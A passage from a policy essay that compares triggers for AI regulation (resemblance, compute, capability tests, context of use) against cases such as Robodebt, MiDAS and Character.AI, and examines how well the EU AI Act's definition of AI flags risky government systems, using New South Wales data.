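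The table shows how the triggers would have applied to the cases. The column for resemblance includes both seeming human and matching human ability.

| Case | Resemblance | Training compute | Capability test | Context of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furby | Caught, as a false alarm | Missed, correctly | Missed, correctly: it couldn't record | Caught only if "secure office" is enough |
| Character.AI | Caught | Uncertain | Caught only if the test covers emotional harm | Caught if the rule covers chatbots used by minors |
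| ChatGPT | Caught by broad definitions | Probably caught, for unrelated duties | Caught only if the test covers emotional harm | Caught if the rule covers chatbots used by minors |
| Robodebt | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if the rule covers automation without AI |
| MiDAS | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if its software falls within the rule |
| Dutch risk model | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
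| Hugging Face breach | Uncertain: the models had expert skills in hacking | Uncertain | Caught if the rule applies during testing | Missed |

Rules based on use fit the three welfare systems well because a regulator knows before launch that an agency will use a system to accuse people of fraud or demand money from them, and doesn't need to know how intelligent the software is.

A general model has no such fixed purpose. One person might use ChatGPT to plan a holiday, another to talk about wanting to die, and a benefits officer to summarize a claimant's file. The AI Act partly addresses this. A company or agency that puts a general system to a high-risk use can take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. But this works only if somebody notices the change, and an officer who pastes case files into a general assistant may never tell her manager or a regulator. Companionship also isn't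 on the list of high-risk uses, so the Act's duties for those uses wouldn't have applied to the conversations at issue in the lawsuits.

The Hugging Face breach is a harder case for such rules because the Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market. A legislature could treat the testing of hacking agents as a risky context, much as it regulates laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. It would then have to specify which models need a secure laboratory, and that again depends on what the models can do.

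### The definition of AI as a gate

Even for welfare systems, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers only software that meets the Act's definition of AI. The European Commission's guidance excludes systems that only follow rules written by people from that definition, so an exact copy of Robodebt would probably not be covered, no matter how many people it accused.

*Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of this gap using a list of 163 automated systems that agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales were using or developing in early 2024. The state's framework for assessing AI includes indicators of "potentially elevated risk". A researcher judged from short descriptions whether each system met those indicators and, separately, whether it counted as AI under the European definition. Both questions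 had a reasonably clear answer for 113 systems.

| | Elevated risk | Not elevated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as AI | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Does not count as AI | 29 | 34 | 63 |
| Total | 49 | 64 | 113 |

The definition of AI covers 41% of the systems with elevated risk (its sensitivity) and excludes 53% of the others (its specificity). Its Youden index is about −0.06, so in this sample it identifies risky systems no better than chance. Of the 50 systems that count as AI, 40% carry elevated risk, compared with 43% of all 113. The risky systems outside the definition include a partly automated decision tree for classifying prison inmates.

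The European list of high-risk uses did much better. Bello y Villarino and colleagues could compare it with the state's indicators for 104 systems, this time ignoring whether each was AI. The list included 25 of the 43 systems that met the state's indicators (58%) and left out 51 of the 61 that didn't (84%), for a Youden index of about 0.42. This comparison overstates how well the list does, because the state's indicators, like the list, depend heavily on how agencies use a system. It measures agreement between two official ideas of risk, neither of which records whether a system hurt anybody.

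The classifications are also rough. A second researcher checked the state's risk ratings for 34 systems and agreed with only 18. Most of the disagreements arose because one of the two researchers couldn't judge the risk from the description. In three cases, the second researcher saw elevated risk where the first saw none. All three systems were chatbots, including one that planned itineraries for visitors. The second researcher was concerned about their autonomy, while the first thought their narrow tasks made them safe.

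New South Wales defines AI as software that performs tasks that would "normally require human intelligence". Bello y Villarino and colleagues found this too vague for outsiders to apply. Read literally, it might include Robodebt, since clerks once judged whether someone had been overpaid. But the state's guidance suggests leaving out simple systems. Officials who are unsure whether a system counts as AI are supposed to apply the state's AI framework, but they have a reason not to, because calling a system AI means more work and outside scrutiny. An agency might keep an old rule-based system to avoid the assessment that a better one would need.

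Canada avoids this problem by applying its federal directive to automated decisions about the public whether or not they involve AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that Australia adopt a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear way to seek review and with business rules open to independent experts. It also recommended that departments disclose when they use automated decision-making. Disclosure is useful even when people are unlikely to become attached to a system, because someone who knows that a formula produced a debt notice has a better chance of finding a mistake in it.

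### Why the cases can't be counted as a sample

Counting these cases can't show whether systems without humanlike features do more damage, because the harms are recorded so differently. Robodebt alone produced unlawful debts for 433,000 people, far more than the number of families suing chatbot companies. But a government that sends false debt notices has a list of everyone it sent them to, while nobody has a list of the people whom a chatbot made lonelier or more dependent, and most of them will never sue.

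Other biases run in the opposite direction, and they probably lead databases built from press coverage to include too many humanlike systems relative to the harm they do. People still write about Furby after a quarter of a century because a talking toy in a spy agency makes a good story, although it harmed nobody. A chatbot's conversation with a dying teenager is shocking and easy to quote. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, may never learn that a formula scored her, so neither she nor a reporter can trace the harm to it. Nobody can say how overrepresented humanlike systems are without an independent count of the harm.

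Case records also leave out nearly all the harmless systems, because people who haven't been injured rarely go to court. The records can prove that a trigger misses some dangerous systems, as a trigger based on human resemblance would miss Robodebt, but they can't show what share of harmless systems it wrongly flags. To calculate that, a regulator needs to know how many humanlike chatbots people use without injury.

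The records also don't show how much of the harm the technology caused. Michigan wanted to recover money, Australian officials kept Robodebt running despite legal advice and tribunal decisions against it, and Dutch officials enforced a severe law. Each government might have harmed many of the same people with clerks and paper forms, though more slowly.

A register such as the one in New South Wales partly avoids the problem by listing systems before anyone has complained about them, including mundane and harmless ones. But it relies on agencies to report what they use, and it leaves out the police. If agencies also recorded how often people successfully challenged each system's decisions, researchers could compare triggers with actual mistakes instead of with one another's estimates of risk.
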